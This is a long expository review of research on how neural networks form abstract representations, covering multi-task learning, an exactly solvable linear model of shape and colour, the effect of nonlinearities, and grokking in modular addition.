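Animals rarely get all the evidence at once. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained recurrent networks to locate a hidden point on a flat sheet from 20 successive noisy, scrambled readings. After the last reading, the network had to output which side of each of several lines the point was on. To test how the networks represented position, they trained a linear readout to recover the point's position from the networks' activity on three quarters of the sheet, then tested it on the remaining quarter. The median r² in that quarter was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a readout trained on the whole sheet.

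They also proved a theorem that applies to any system, whatever its design, whose answers give the correct probabilities. Such a system must hold an estimate of the hidden point in its internal state if it has at least as many tasks as latent variables, the boundaries together cover every dimension, and the readings are noisy. With commonly used output functions, a linear readout can recover this estimate, at least approximately.

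Noise is needed because it makes the probability of each answer depend on the point's distance from the line between "yes" and "no". Suppose the readings so far leave an uncertainty of 0.1 in each direction. If the correct answer to one question is "yes, with 84 per cent probability", the best estimate of the point lies 0.1 beyond that question's line. At 98 per cent, it lies about 0.2 beyond. The distances from two lines that cross are enough to fix the point. Without noise, every answer would be certain and would reveal only which side of the line the point was on.

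The experimental results were consistent with this. Networks trained with more noise generalised better, and networks with three tasks and a lot of noise did as well as networks with twelve tasks and less noise, despite getting fewer training answers right. The guarantee requires this noise, but Johnston and Fusi's networks became abstract without it. Vafidis and colleagues also tried small transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. These became abstract with fewer tasks than the recurrent networks needed, and generalised almost perfectly whenever there were at least as many tasks as variables.

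Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, asked which layout of a representation would make new tasks easiest to learn. They calculated the average error of a simple linear readout over all yes-or-no tasks that share the same latent variables. The best layout gives each variable its own direction, but does not always represent the variables at the same scale. When the readout has few examples to learn from, the best layout shrinks the variables that are least informative about the answers, and it expands them again as examples accumulate. So even a system that gives each variable its own direction may benefit from playing down some detail until it has enough experience to use it.

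### Seven tasks and one map

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers to complete strings of characters that name cities by arbitrary numbers and give the answer to a geometric question about them. The study used 5,075 real cities, but the models never received their coordinates. The seven tasks concerned distances between cities, angles, compass directions, triangle areas, perimeters, whether two line segments between cities cross, and whether a city lies inside a shape.

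Models each trained on a single task developed very different layouts. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task a curved sheet and the compass task separate fragments, although a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from most of them. Park compared models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between cities in one model match those in another, with 1 for a perfect match. CKA rose when models learned two or three tasks each, reaching about 0.85 in the later layers even between models with no task in common.

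In a model trained on all seven tasks, the two directions in which activity varied most formed a recognisable map of the world, visible without a probe. Models could not learn the crossing task alone, but they learned it when Park paired it with any of the others. These results are a controlled example of the convergence that researchers have reported between large models, although Park tested only one kind of network.

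The second half of the study is less encouraging. Park invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and trained the seven-task model further on questions about them. If the model used one map for all seven tasks, learning where the new cities are from one task should help with the other six. Further training on angles did help with the other tasks, but after further training on distances, the model could use the new cities only for distance questions.

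Adding a second task did not fix this. Park tried all 21 pairs of tasks and compared each pair with the better of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included distance tended to do worse, so distance was interfering with what the model could have learned from the other task. In these models, a probe trained on the ordinary cities also misplaced Atlantis, with errors nearly ten times as large as when the further training left out distance. A model trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so its mid-ocean location did not cause the errors.

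Distance was also the task whose layout differed most from the others when models learned each task alone. Park suggests that further training on distance stores the new cities in directions that the shared map does not use. The evidence for this hypothesis is a correlation involving one outlying task in small models. Whatever the cause, a model that answers every question from a shared map can still fail to add new information to it.

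### Broad data

The tasks in all these studies have right answers. In *Absolute abstraction*, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) consider networks that learn from unlabelled data, and argue that abstraction in these networks depends on the breadth of the data as well as the depth of the network. Researchers often attribute abstraction to depth, as Buckner does for image classifiers, but nothing in the training of a very deep network that sees only pictures of the digit 2 would lead it to represent anything more general than varieties of 2.

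The argument is adapted from the renormalisation group, a method physicists use to find large-scale behaviour by repeatedly averaging out small details and rescaling what is left. In it, a representation is a list of yes-or-no features, ordered from coarse to fine, together with the probability of each combination. Suppose a network's representation covers the animals of Earth and must now cover those of many planets. The network adds a new coarse feature for the widest distinction in the new data. Since its capacity is fixed, it must also use features more sparingly and drop the finest one, which might be the difference between whales and dolphins.

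Repeating this step leads to the same set of probabilities wherever it starts. These probabilities are closely related to the Hierarchical Feature Model, in which the probability of a combination of features depends only on its finest active feature. If that feature is number k in the list, the probability is proportional to e^(−gk), where g is an adjustable constant. With three features and e^(−g) set to one third, an item has no features 59 per cent of the time and only the coarsest one 20 per cent of the time. Each of the four combinations that include the finest feature has a probability of about 2 per cent. These probabilities do not depend on whether the items are animals, digits or clothes, which is why Orientale Caputo and colleagues call such a representation absolutely abstract.

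Orientale Caputo and colleagues tested the idea on two kinds of network while widening the data in stages, from the digit 2 to all ten digits, then to letters and pictures of clothing. In auto-encoders, which squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, the activity in the narrow layer came closer to the predicted pattern as both depth and the breadth of the data increased. The same was generally true of deep belief networks, which are stacks of layers that learn to generate images like those in the training data. At a fixed depth, however, their match to the predicted pattern improved at first as the data widened and then got worse. In one series, adding photographs made the representation collapse, which they attribute to the networks' limited capacity.

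The comparison is also generous, because the researchers reordered the units and adjusted g to make the match as close as possible before measuring it. The match concerns only how often each combination of active units occurs, whatever those units stand for, so a good score does not show that the network would learn a new task faster. The proposal is still useful because it explains why a network would discard fine detail even without a task, which is that it needs the room for something broader.

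### Which tasks a network learns

The number of tasks is a poor guide to how abstract a network's layout will be if the tasks have nothing in common. Johnston and Fusi showed this with grid tasks, in which they divided the range of each of the five variables into two or three parts, giving 32 or 243 compartments, and assigned each compartment to yes or no at random. Knowing the answers to one such task is almost no help in predicting the answers to another, so fifteen tasks require about fifteen directions, and the five variables lose their special role. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not form a strongly abstract layout, and finer grids made the layout less abstract.

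Adding some of the original questions to the training restored abstraction. A network that learned 15 of them stayed strongly abstract even alongside 45 grid tasks. The original questions reinforced one another, while each grid task added a small, different distortion. The resulting layout was mostly flat with a bend in it, much like the one Bernardi and colleagues found in monkeys.

The network failed differently when items with similar latent variables had almost unrelated inputs. Probes for new questions still did well on the unseen half, but estimates of the variables fell to chance. Johnston and Fusi suspect that the network needs inputs in which a linear readout can already separate the items. The brain may have to expand its sensory signals into many dimensions before it can reduce them to a few.

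Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, define precisely how much detail a set of tasks requires. Two items belong to the same group if they have the same correct answer on every task. These groups are the coarsest description that is sufficient for all the tasks. For example, if items come in two shapes and two colours, naming the shape requires two groups, and naming both shape and colour requires four. Adding a task can split groups but never join them, so a detail irrelevant to ten tasks may become relevant with the eleventh.

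Two networks can score almost the same on their original task but differ in how well they learn new tasks from a few examples. In experiments on a standard set of images in 100 categories, paired networks differed by only 0.0036 on average in their original-task scores. One network in each pair had also learned to preserve distinctions that later tasks were expected to need, and it scored 0.17 higher on tasks learned from a few examples. In a related comparison, the advantage shrank to 0.024 when examples were plentiful, too little to distinguish from no advantage.

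The choice of tasks affects how a network arranges the groups it distinguishes, as well as which groups it distinguishes. Suppose a network learns to classify items by colour and by whether they are "red square or blue circle". These two tasks require the same four groups as classifying by shape and colour. Both labels are balanced and neither predicts the other, so the proof by Wang and colleagues also applies to them when the inputs are unstructured. The best layout is again a perfect square, but it is the scrambled one, from which no linear probe can read the shape.

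## A network whose learning of shape and colour can be solved exactly

The theorem by Wang and colleagues identifies the best layout for a network that names both shape and colour. It does not show how the layout changes as the network learns, or what happens when the training answers are messy. Yang and colleagues answered both questions for a network simple enough to solve exactly. Their formulas show how abstract the network's representation is at every moment of training, and they extended some of these formulas to deeper networks.

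### Signal and interaction

The network is linear, meaning that its units compute only weighted sums. One set of weights turns the input into a hidden representation, and a second set, the readout, turns that into an output. The network can learn only linear relations, but its learning is still complicated because the effect of changing one set of weights depends on the current size of the other.

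The training items are red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in equal numbers. As before, s is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue. Any representation r that depends only on shape and colour splits into four parts:

r(s, c) = m + s a + c b + sc d

Here m is the average over all items, a is the part that follows shape, b is the part that follows colour, and d is the interaction between the two. The step from circle to square is 2(a + d) for red items and 2(a − d) for blue ones. If d were zero, the two steps would be equal. Yang and colleagues therefore call a the signal and d the noise, although d is not random.

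If a and d are at right angles, one number determines how well the two steps line up. This is the noise-to-signal ratio ν = ‖d‖²/‖a‖², and the cosine of the angle between the steps is

score = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

This is the parallelism score for shape. For the bent square of coloured shapes, ν is k², which is 0 for the flat square and 1 for the tetrahedron. The score is negative if the interaction is stronger than the signal.

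The inputs and the training answers, or targets, each have their own ratio, νₓ for the inputs and νᵧ for the targets. Targets that specify the shape and the colour separately have νᵧ = 0. If the network must also output half the product sc, νᵧ = 0.25. Few people would design such targets, but Yang and colleagues point out that nobody designs the targets for a language model learning to predict the next word, and these may well contain interactions.

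The exact solution requires symmetry. The four kinds of item must be equally common, the four parts must be at right angles to one another, and swapping squares with circles or red with blue must leave the pattern of similarities unchanged. A training set in which nine in ten squares are red breaks these conditions, so the theory does not cover a network that learns to guess shape from colour.

### Where training ends

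Under these conditions, each part of the hidden representation grows independently of the others. Let λ be the strength of one part, which is proportional to its squared length. Then

dλ/dt = 2γpqλ/(1 + γλ)²

where p and q are the strengths of the same part in the inputs and the targets. The constant γ comes from a penalty on large readout weights, and a weaker penalty means a larger γ.

While λ is small, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 and the part grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to pq. Once λ is large, the readout reproduces this part of the targets almost perfectly, so little error remains to drive further growth. From then on, λ grows only in proportion to √(pqt). The ratio of interaction to signal therefore settles at the square root of νₓνᵧ, and the score at the end of training is

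final score = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ))/(1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

If either ratio is 0, the final score is 1. Clean targets are therefore enough to produce a perfectly abstract layout from tangled inputs, which agrees with the result by Wang and colleagues. Clean inputs are also enough, even when the targets are messy, though this is less obvious.

Suppose the inputs form a tetrahedron, so νₓ = 1, and the targets have νᵧ = 0.25. The inputs have a score of 0 and the targets a score of 0.6. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so the network ends with a score of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

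More layers bring the network closer to its targets. With L hidden layers, the ratio in the last one ends at

ν = νₓ^(1/(L+1)) × νᵧ^(L/(L+1))

Three hidden layers give a ratio of 0.25^(3/4), or about 0.35, and a score of 0.48. As the number of layers grows, the score approaches 0.6, the score of the targets. In the network with three hidden layers, each layer multiplies the ratio by the same factor, about 0.71, so the scores from first to last are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.48. Adding layers raises the score only because the targets in this example are more abstract than the inputs. If the inputs were more abstract than the targets, extra layers would lower the score. The derivation also assumes that every layer amplifies a given part by the same amount.

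A score is easier to judge as an error rate. Yang and colleagues consider a probe that learns shape from red items and then classifies blue ones. Its error rate is approximately

error ≈ Φ(−g × score)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The number g is half the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, divided by the standard deviation of blue items along the probe's direction. When the score is 1, this is how many standard deviations each average lies from the boundary. The table uses g = 2.

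| Representation | Ratio ν | Score | Probe errors on blue items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any depth, targets without interaction | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| Limit of many hidden layers | 0.25 | 0.60 | 12% |
| Three hidden layers | 0.35 | 0.48 | 17% |
| One hidden layer | 0.50 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Raw inputs | 1 | 0 | 50% |

With a negative score, the probe would do worse than chance. These figures somewhat overstate how well the probe would do, because the formula first moves the boundary to the midpoint between the blue squares and the blue circles, which is impossible without having seen any blue items. The separation between the classes may also change during training, which would change the error rate even if the score stayed the same.

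### Almost perfect for a while

The size of the initial weights affects how the score changes during training, but not its final value. In the example, νₓνᵧ is 0.25, so the signal at first grows at four times the rate of the interaction. In the time the signal takes to become 10,000 times stronger, the interaction becomes only 10 times stronger. If they start out equal, the ratio of interaction to signal falls from 1 to 0.001 and the score reaches 0.998. The signal's growth then slows because little error is left to correct. The interaction is still growing quickly, so the ratio rises and the score falls back towards 0.33.

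The signal can get this far ahead only if it starts very weak. The table shows the exact solution for the same example, with the signal and interaction starting out equal. The starting strength is γλ, and the unit of time is how long a weak signal takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

| Starting strength | Highest score | When the score is above 0.9 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | never | 0.33 |
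| 0.1 | 0.65 | never | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | from 4 to 23 | 0.33 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | from 4 to 55 | 0.33 |

With smaller initial weights, the score first passes 0.9 at almost the same time but declines later. Yang and colleagues prove that the time spent near perfect abstraction grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the starting strength, so it can be made arbitrarily long. For a training run of any fixed length, small enough initial weights leave the network almost perfectly abstract when the run stops, and measuring the score then would not reveal that it is temporary.

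The two extremes correspond to rich and lazy learning. Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks*, explain that a lazy network solves a task mainly by adjusting its readout and leaves its internal representation almost unchanged. A rich network changes weights throughout, so the task reshapes the representation. Rich learning can remove information that the task does not need, so "rich" does not mean detailed. Small initial weights tend to produce rich learning and large ones lazy learning.

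In the lazy limit of the model by Yang and colleagues, the score never rises above its final value, and the time needed to reach that value grows roughly with the square of the starting strength. In a run of ordinary length, a very lazy network would therefore mostly keep its initial layout, which is roughly the layout of the inputs when the initial weights are random.

The relative size of the two layers' weights also affects learning, as well as their overall size. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the learning of a similar linear network and varied this relative size. A large enough difference between the layers can make learning lazy even when the weights are small overall. *Get rich quick* (2024) reports that unequal initial weights can also speed up rich learning, so an imbalance does not always favour lazy learning.

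Farrell and colleagues describe an experiment that looked for the same distinction in people, who judged pictures of trees by their leaves in one context and by their branches in another. Brain scans suggested that representations were lazy in early sensory areas and richer in higher areas such as the posterior parietal cortex. It is less clear what counts as a brain's initial weights. An infant's connections may be weak, but an adult learning a new task starts with connections shaped by a lifetime of other tasks.

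The rise and fall of the score is also the prediction that depends most on a simplification. Yang and colleagues assume that the readout is always the best possible one for the current representation, as if it learned far faster than the rest of the network. They compared this idealised training with ordinary training, in which both sets of weights learn at the same rate. The scores were close late in training but differed early on, when the idealised score peaked. However, when they trained a small image classifier in the ordinary way, its score also did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1.

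### What a nonlinearity does to the layout

Most networks apply a nonlinearity to each weighted sum, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is s + c. The sum is 2 for the red square, 0 for the blue square and the red circle, and −2 for the blue circle. ReLU changes the last value to 0, so the output is

(1 + s + c + sc)/2

The weighted sum has no interaction, but the output has one as strong as the shape signal. ReLU adds no interaction to a unit that responds only to shape, because it turns the unit's values of 1 and −1 into 1 and 0, which still depend only on shape.

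Yang and colleagues prove a general version, which they call the attenuation law, for a layer with infinitely many units that each receive a random mixture of the variables. At any moment in training, the score after the nonlinearity is the score before it times a factor between 0 and 1. The proof covers ReLU, leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of removing them) and erf, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends.

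According to the formula, ReLU lowers the score of a flat square centred on zero from 1 to 0.47, and that of a bent square from 0.6 to 0.32. Erf treats positive and negative values symmetrically, so the centred flat square keeps its score of 1. Erf does lower the bent square's score, but only to 0.46 even when the erf is very steep.

The attenuation law applies to very wide networks whose units remain random mixtures, but it need not hold once units have specialised in single variables. In the best ReLU networks that Wang and colleagues describe, for example, each active unit responds to one value of one label, and the networks keep a perfect square after the nonlinearity.

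ReLU also changes what the network learns. If the targets specify shape and colour separately, a linear network ends with a score of 1 whatever its inputs. Yang and colleagues calculated that when shape and colour are equally strong, the weighted sums in a ReLU network reach a score of 1 only if the input ratio νₓ is at most 1. Their formula gives a score of 0.47 for a ratio of 2 and −0.08 for a ratio of 4, and the score approaches −1 as the ratio increases further. Erf networks stay close to the linear law as long as the curve is gentle and the penalty on the readout is weak enough.

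Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, had already found this difference in experiments. They trained small networks on four random clusters of inputs, with "yes" as the correct answer for two clusters and "no" for the other two. Some networks used ReLU and others used tanh, another S-shaped function. Probes could read the trained answer from both kinds of network. As training went on, probes for the other ways of pairing the clusters became more accurate on the ReLU networks and less accurate on the tanh networks. The tanh networks were moving towards a merged representation, while the ReLU networks kept distinctions that the task did not require.

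Alleman and colleagues trace this to how individual units learn. Items for which a ReLU unit outputs zero don't affect its incoming weights. Each adjustment therefore pushes the unit further towards the items that already activate it, and different units come to specialise in different items. All four clusters affect a tanh unit's weights unless its output is close to one of its limits, so the unit comes to follow whatever distinguishes "yes" from "no". Adding enough noise to the inputs during training made the tanh networks behave more like the ReLU ones.

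The choice of nonlinearity can therefore affect how much irrelevant detail survives, even when the task and data stay the same. Yang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this may help explain why functions like ReLU work well for predicting the next word, where the inputs have a lot of structure but designers cannot clean up the targets.

### Tests on images, words and monkeys

Yang and colleagues tested whether the laws hold outside their simple model by training small ResNets, image networks in which each block adds its output to its input. The pictures came from 3dshapes, a collection of computer-drawn scenes, and showed a red or blue cube or sphere. The floor and wall colours varied, as did the object's size and orientation. The researchers added an interaction to the targets because the linear theory gives a final score of 1 without one.

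They trained 20 networks for each setting. The highest score fell as the initial weights got larger, and the final score rose as the number of blocks went from two to eight. In the eight-block networks, later blocks were more abstract than earlier ones. All three trends go in the direction the theory predicts. Only the directions were compared, because the exact formulas do not apply to networks this complicated.

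The attenuation law suggests that removing a nonlinearity just before reading the representation could give better probes from large models. Yang and colleagues tried this on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, using the same pictures. In one block at a time, they replaced the nonlinearity with a step that passes its input on unchanged, then measured the shape score at the end of that block. The score rose or stayed the same in all 24 blocks.

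They did the same in the last block of Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, with 18 language pairs and 80 word pairs for each. For every word pair, such as "man" and "hombre", they subtracted one word's representation from the other's. The score was the average cosine between these differences. They also trained a probe on 40 of the word pairs to tell the two languages apart and tested it on the other 40.

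| Gemma 4, average over 18 language pairs | Original model | Nonlinearity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction score | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Probe accuracy on new words | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The score rose for all 18 language pairs, but accuracy improved by an average of less than one word per 80-word test. Accuracy fell for one pair, French and Spanish, from 85.0 to 83.8 per cent, a difference of one word. In the original model, a probe can transfer well despite a low score, because the error also depends on how far apart the classes are, and a probe trained on 40 pairs can average out much of what is peculiar to each word.

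Both experiments test the law only loosely. The two models use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that the proof does not cover. The law also compares a representation immediately before and after a nonlinearity, but these measurements were taken after another set of weights and included the output of earlier blocks.

The depth law suggests that later stages of a brain's visual pathway should be more abstract than earlier ones, if they are closer to the signals that drive learning. To test this, Yang and colleagues analysed existing recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques. They used responses to pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs, with table legs counted as limbs. The score for limbs, for example, compares the step from boats to tables with the step from fruits to animals.

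The scores for both properties were about 0.68 higher in IT than in V4, with the same number of recording sites from each area. Probes trained to classify a property on one pair of categories and tested on the other pair were also more accurate in IT.

| Property | Probe accuracy in V4 | Probe accuracy in IT |
|---|---|---|
| Has limbs | 37% | 60% |
| Is natural | 39% | 66% |

Chance is 50 per cent, so the probes trained on V4 were wrong more often than right. The probe formula gives below-chance accuracy when the two steps point in partly opposite directions.

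The pattern also fits the earlier finding by Lindsey and Issa that IT separates object identity from pose and background better than V4 does. However, the comparison uses only four categories with eight objects each, and 70 of the 88 recording sites in V4 came from one animal. It also doesn't explain why IT is more abstract. In the theory, depth helps because the targets have less interaction than the inputs, but nobody knows what serves as the targets for a monkey's visual system. A pathway that gradually replaced details of outline and texture with information about the kind of object could produce the same increase in abstraction for other reasons.

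## A small network that memorises sums and then finds the rule

Addition with a remainder gives a network thousands of inputs to tell apart, compared with four for shape and colour, and makes the irrelevant detail easy to count. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112, divide by 113 and give the remainder, so 60 + 70 = 130 becomes 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs but only 113 answers. Each answer belongs to 113 pairs, and once the network has the remainder, it no longer matters which pair it received. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes between 4 and 6. It can store the training pairs in a kind of lookup table or find a rule that also covers the other pairs.

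Some small networks first memorise their training examples and later find the rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of all possible division problems modulo 97. It got almost all of these right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half it barely improved for 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to do equally well. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. The delay was longer with less training data. When the task was to combine reorderings of five objects and the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the pairs, each percentage point removed raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent.

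### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs modulo 113, and it generalised after about 10,000 steps.

The first set of weights places every number on five circles. On one circle, each increase of 1 moves the number 14/113 of a full turn, so an increase of 113 makes exactly 14 turns and returns it to the same point. Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 113 therefore share a point, as 130 and 17 would. On the other circles, the step is 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.

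The middle layers multiply these values together, which adds the angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The last set of weights compares the angle A + B with the angle C of every possible answer. An answer's score is cos(A + B − C), which equals 1 only when the angles match. This step needs only a weighted sum, because the score is cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C, and C is fixed for each answer. The network adds the scores from all five circles and gives the answer with the highest total.

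The sum 60 + 70 shows how this works on the first circle. Since 60 × 14 = 840, which is 7 × 113 + 49, the number 60 lies 49/113 of a turn from the start, at 156.1 degrees. In the same way, 70 lies at 76/113 of a turn, or 242.1 degrees. The first identity gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786, and the second gives 0.619. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, or 12/113 of a turn, which is the position of 17 (17 × 14 = 2 × 113 + 12).

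Using only one circle would leave very little margin for error. On the first circle, for example, 25 is almost at the same point as 17 and scores 0.998. The table gives the scores of four possible answers when all the circles count equally.

| Step on the circle | 17 | 18 | 25 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14/113 of a turn | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35/113 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41/113 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
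| 42/113 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52/113 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33, so five circles together leave a wide gap.

### Removing the circles

The circular patterns in the weights could be a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether the trained network relied on them. They split its outputs into waves of different frequencies, with each circle corresponding to one frequency. Removing any one of the five key frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70 per cent.

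They also intervened one layer earlier. The cosines and sines for five circles take up ten directions in the space of neural activity. The loss halved when the researchers kept only those directions, and rose to 5.27 when they removed them, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). The recordings from monkeys and patients lacked this kind of causal test. Four more networks, trained from different initial weights, used three or four circles each, with different steps.

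### Three phases

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure the rule and the lookup table separately. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the outputs, so it falls as the rule improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it stays low only while the network can fit those pairs without the rule.

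In the memorisation phase, the first 1,400 steps, training loss and excluded loss fell together while test loss stayed high. Nanda and colleagues call the next phase, from step 1,400 to step 9,400, circuit formation. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network moved from the table to the rule, but training and test loss barely changed. In the cleanup phase, from step 9,400 to step 14,000, the memorised part shrank and test loss dropped suddenly. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), this drop comes late because the memorised part interferes with the rule until the rule is strong enough to compete.

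These progress measures show gradual change behind a sudden jump, but the researchers needed the finished network to define them. The measures also don't predict when the jump will come.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how these frequencies arise in two-layer networks that add modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest, with its incoming and outgoing weights best aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. When the researchers held out a quarter of the pairs, the network first memorised the rest using a messy mixture of frequencies. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, then pruned the weaker frequencies.

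### What is left of the pair

Cleanup removes the lookup table, but the hidden layer still holds a good deal of information about which pair the network received. Suppose a neuron adds cos A and cos B and squares the result. Its output is

1 + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B) + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B

Only the cos(A + B) term depends on the sum alone, and it accounts for 1/(1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼), or two fifths, of the output's variation. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, point out that even an ideal network of such neurons reaches only two fifths. In their networks, which used ReLU and added modulo 31, the share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent.

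The output layer cancels most of the remaining unwanted terms by combining neurons whose waves are shifted relative to one another. He and colleagues prove that in an idealised network this leaves two false peaks, one at twice each input number, both half as high as the true peak. For 60 + 70, they fall at 7 and 27.

The transformer does not need this leftover detail. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the waves in the neurons' activity that depend on the sum, the loss fell by 77 per cent. The network gives the same answer for all 113 pairs with the same sum, but its hidden layer still represents them differently.

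### Why a penalty on weights favours the rule

Power and colleagues had already found that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A network that gets every training pair right can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights, but weight decay penalises large weights. Training therefore favours the solution that gives the most confidence for a given size of weights.

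A lookup table needs more weight for every pair it stores, while the rule needs the same amount for a hundred pairs as for ten thousand. The rule therefore needs less weight than the table only when the amount of data exceeds some critical level. Grokking occurs when the rule needs less weight but is slower to learn, so the network learns the table first and gradually replaces it with the rule.

To measure how large the weights must be for memorising, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which leave no rule to find. As the number of pairs grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach a given level of confidence, while networks that used the rule did not.

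The theory also predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues took networks that had generalised perfectly and continued training them on only some of the same pairs. Below a critical number of pairs, test accuracy fell almost to zero. As the theory predicts, that number hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay. In another 200 runs near the critical number, at least six ended with partial generalisation, including one with 83 per cent test accuracy. The pair's identity is irrelevant to the task however much data there is, but these networks stop relying on it only when memorising needs larger weights than computing the sum.

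### Other explanations of the delay

This account does not fit well with the run that took Power and colleagues close to a million steps, because that run used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may have a similar bias of its own.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, attribute the delay to updates that mostly scale up the network's outputs once it has fitted its training pairs. This scaling lowers the loss without changing any answer. Without weight decay, the outputs can grow so far apart that the computer's rounding makes the loss exactly zero, and learning stops. Prieto and colleagues replaced the step that turns outputs into probabilities with one less prone to rounding errors. Networks trained on 40 per cent of the pairs modulo 113 then grokked without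 weight decay, while their weights grew substantially. With an optimiser that removes the scaling part of each update, the networks generalised without the long delay.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, produce a delay in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. One weak feature always gives the right answer, and hundreds of noise features can be combined to fit the training examples by chance. The noise features fit quickly and the weak one grows slowly, a gap in speed that resembles the shift from lazy to rich learning. The final weight on the useful feature, where 1 is ideal, is

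1 − λ/(εq)

or zero if this is negative. Here λ is the weight decay, ε is the strength of the useful feature, and q is the share of the answers' variation that the noise features cannot fit. With 360 noise features and 400 examples, q is about 0.1. If ε is 0.01, a weight decay of 0.0001 gives a final weight of 0.9, and a weight decay of 0.001 gives zero. So the delay does not require weight decay, and too much of it prevents the model from learning the useful feature at all.

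Grokking can also occur without competing circuits. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights, and used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*. The choice of training pairs matters as well as their number. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes a way of splitting the data that reliably prevents the late improvement, with the same network, optimiser and amount of data.

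When training uses weight decay, though, it often determines how long grokking takes. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a delay inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, and finds the same scaling in modular addition. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and weight decays. Some runs only memorised the training pairs, some grokked, some learned the pairs and then lost them, and some never fitted them.

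These results show that grokking does not always require weight decay and that falling weights are not a reliable sign of it. The results mostly concern when grokking happens. The relapse on a reduced training set is still the best evidence for why a network with a penalty on its weights ends up using the rule instead of memorised sums.

### Other networks and other tasks

Some networks average the two points on each circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies in a direction halfway between the two, so it still encodes the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are. Researchers first treated this "pizza" method and the angle-adding "clock" as different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition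 in Neural Networks*, they argue that all of these networks use versions of one method.

In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and combining the frequencies leaves only one. The Chinese remainder theorem does something similar in exact arithmetic. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Because 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use this way, and the circles provide an approximate substitute. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their trained networks follow this pattern, except for the simplest design, which has one hidden layer and no trainable first step and uses every available frequency.

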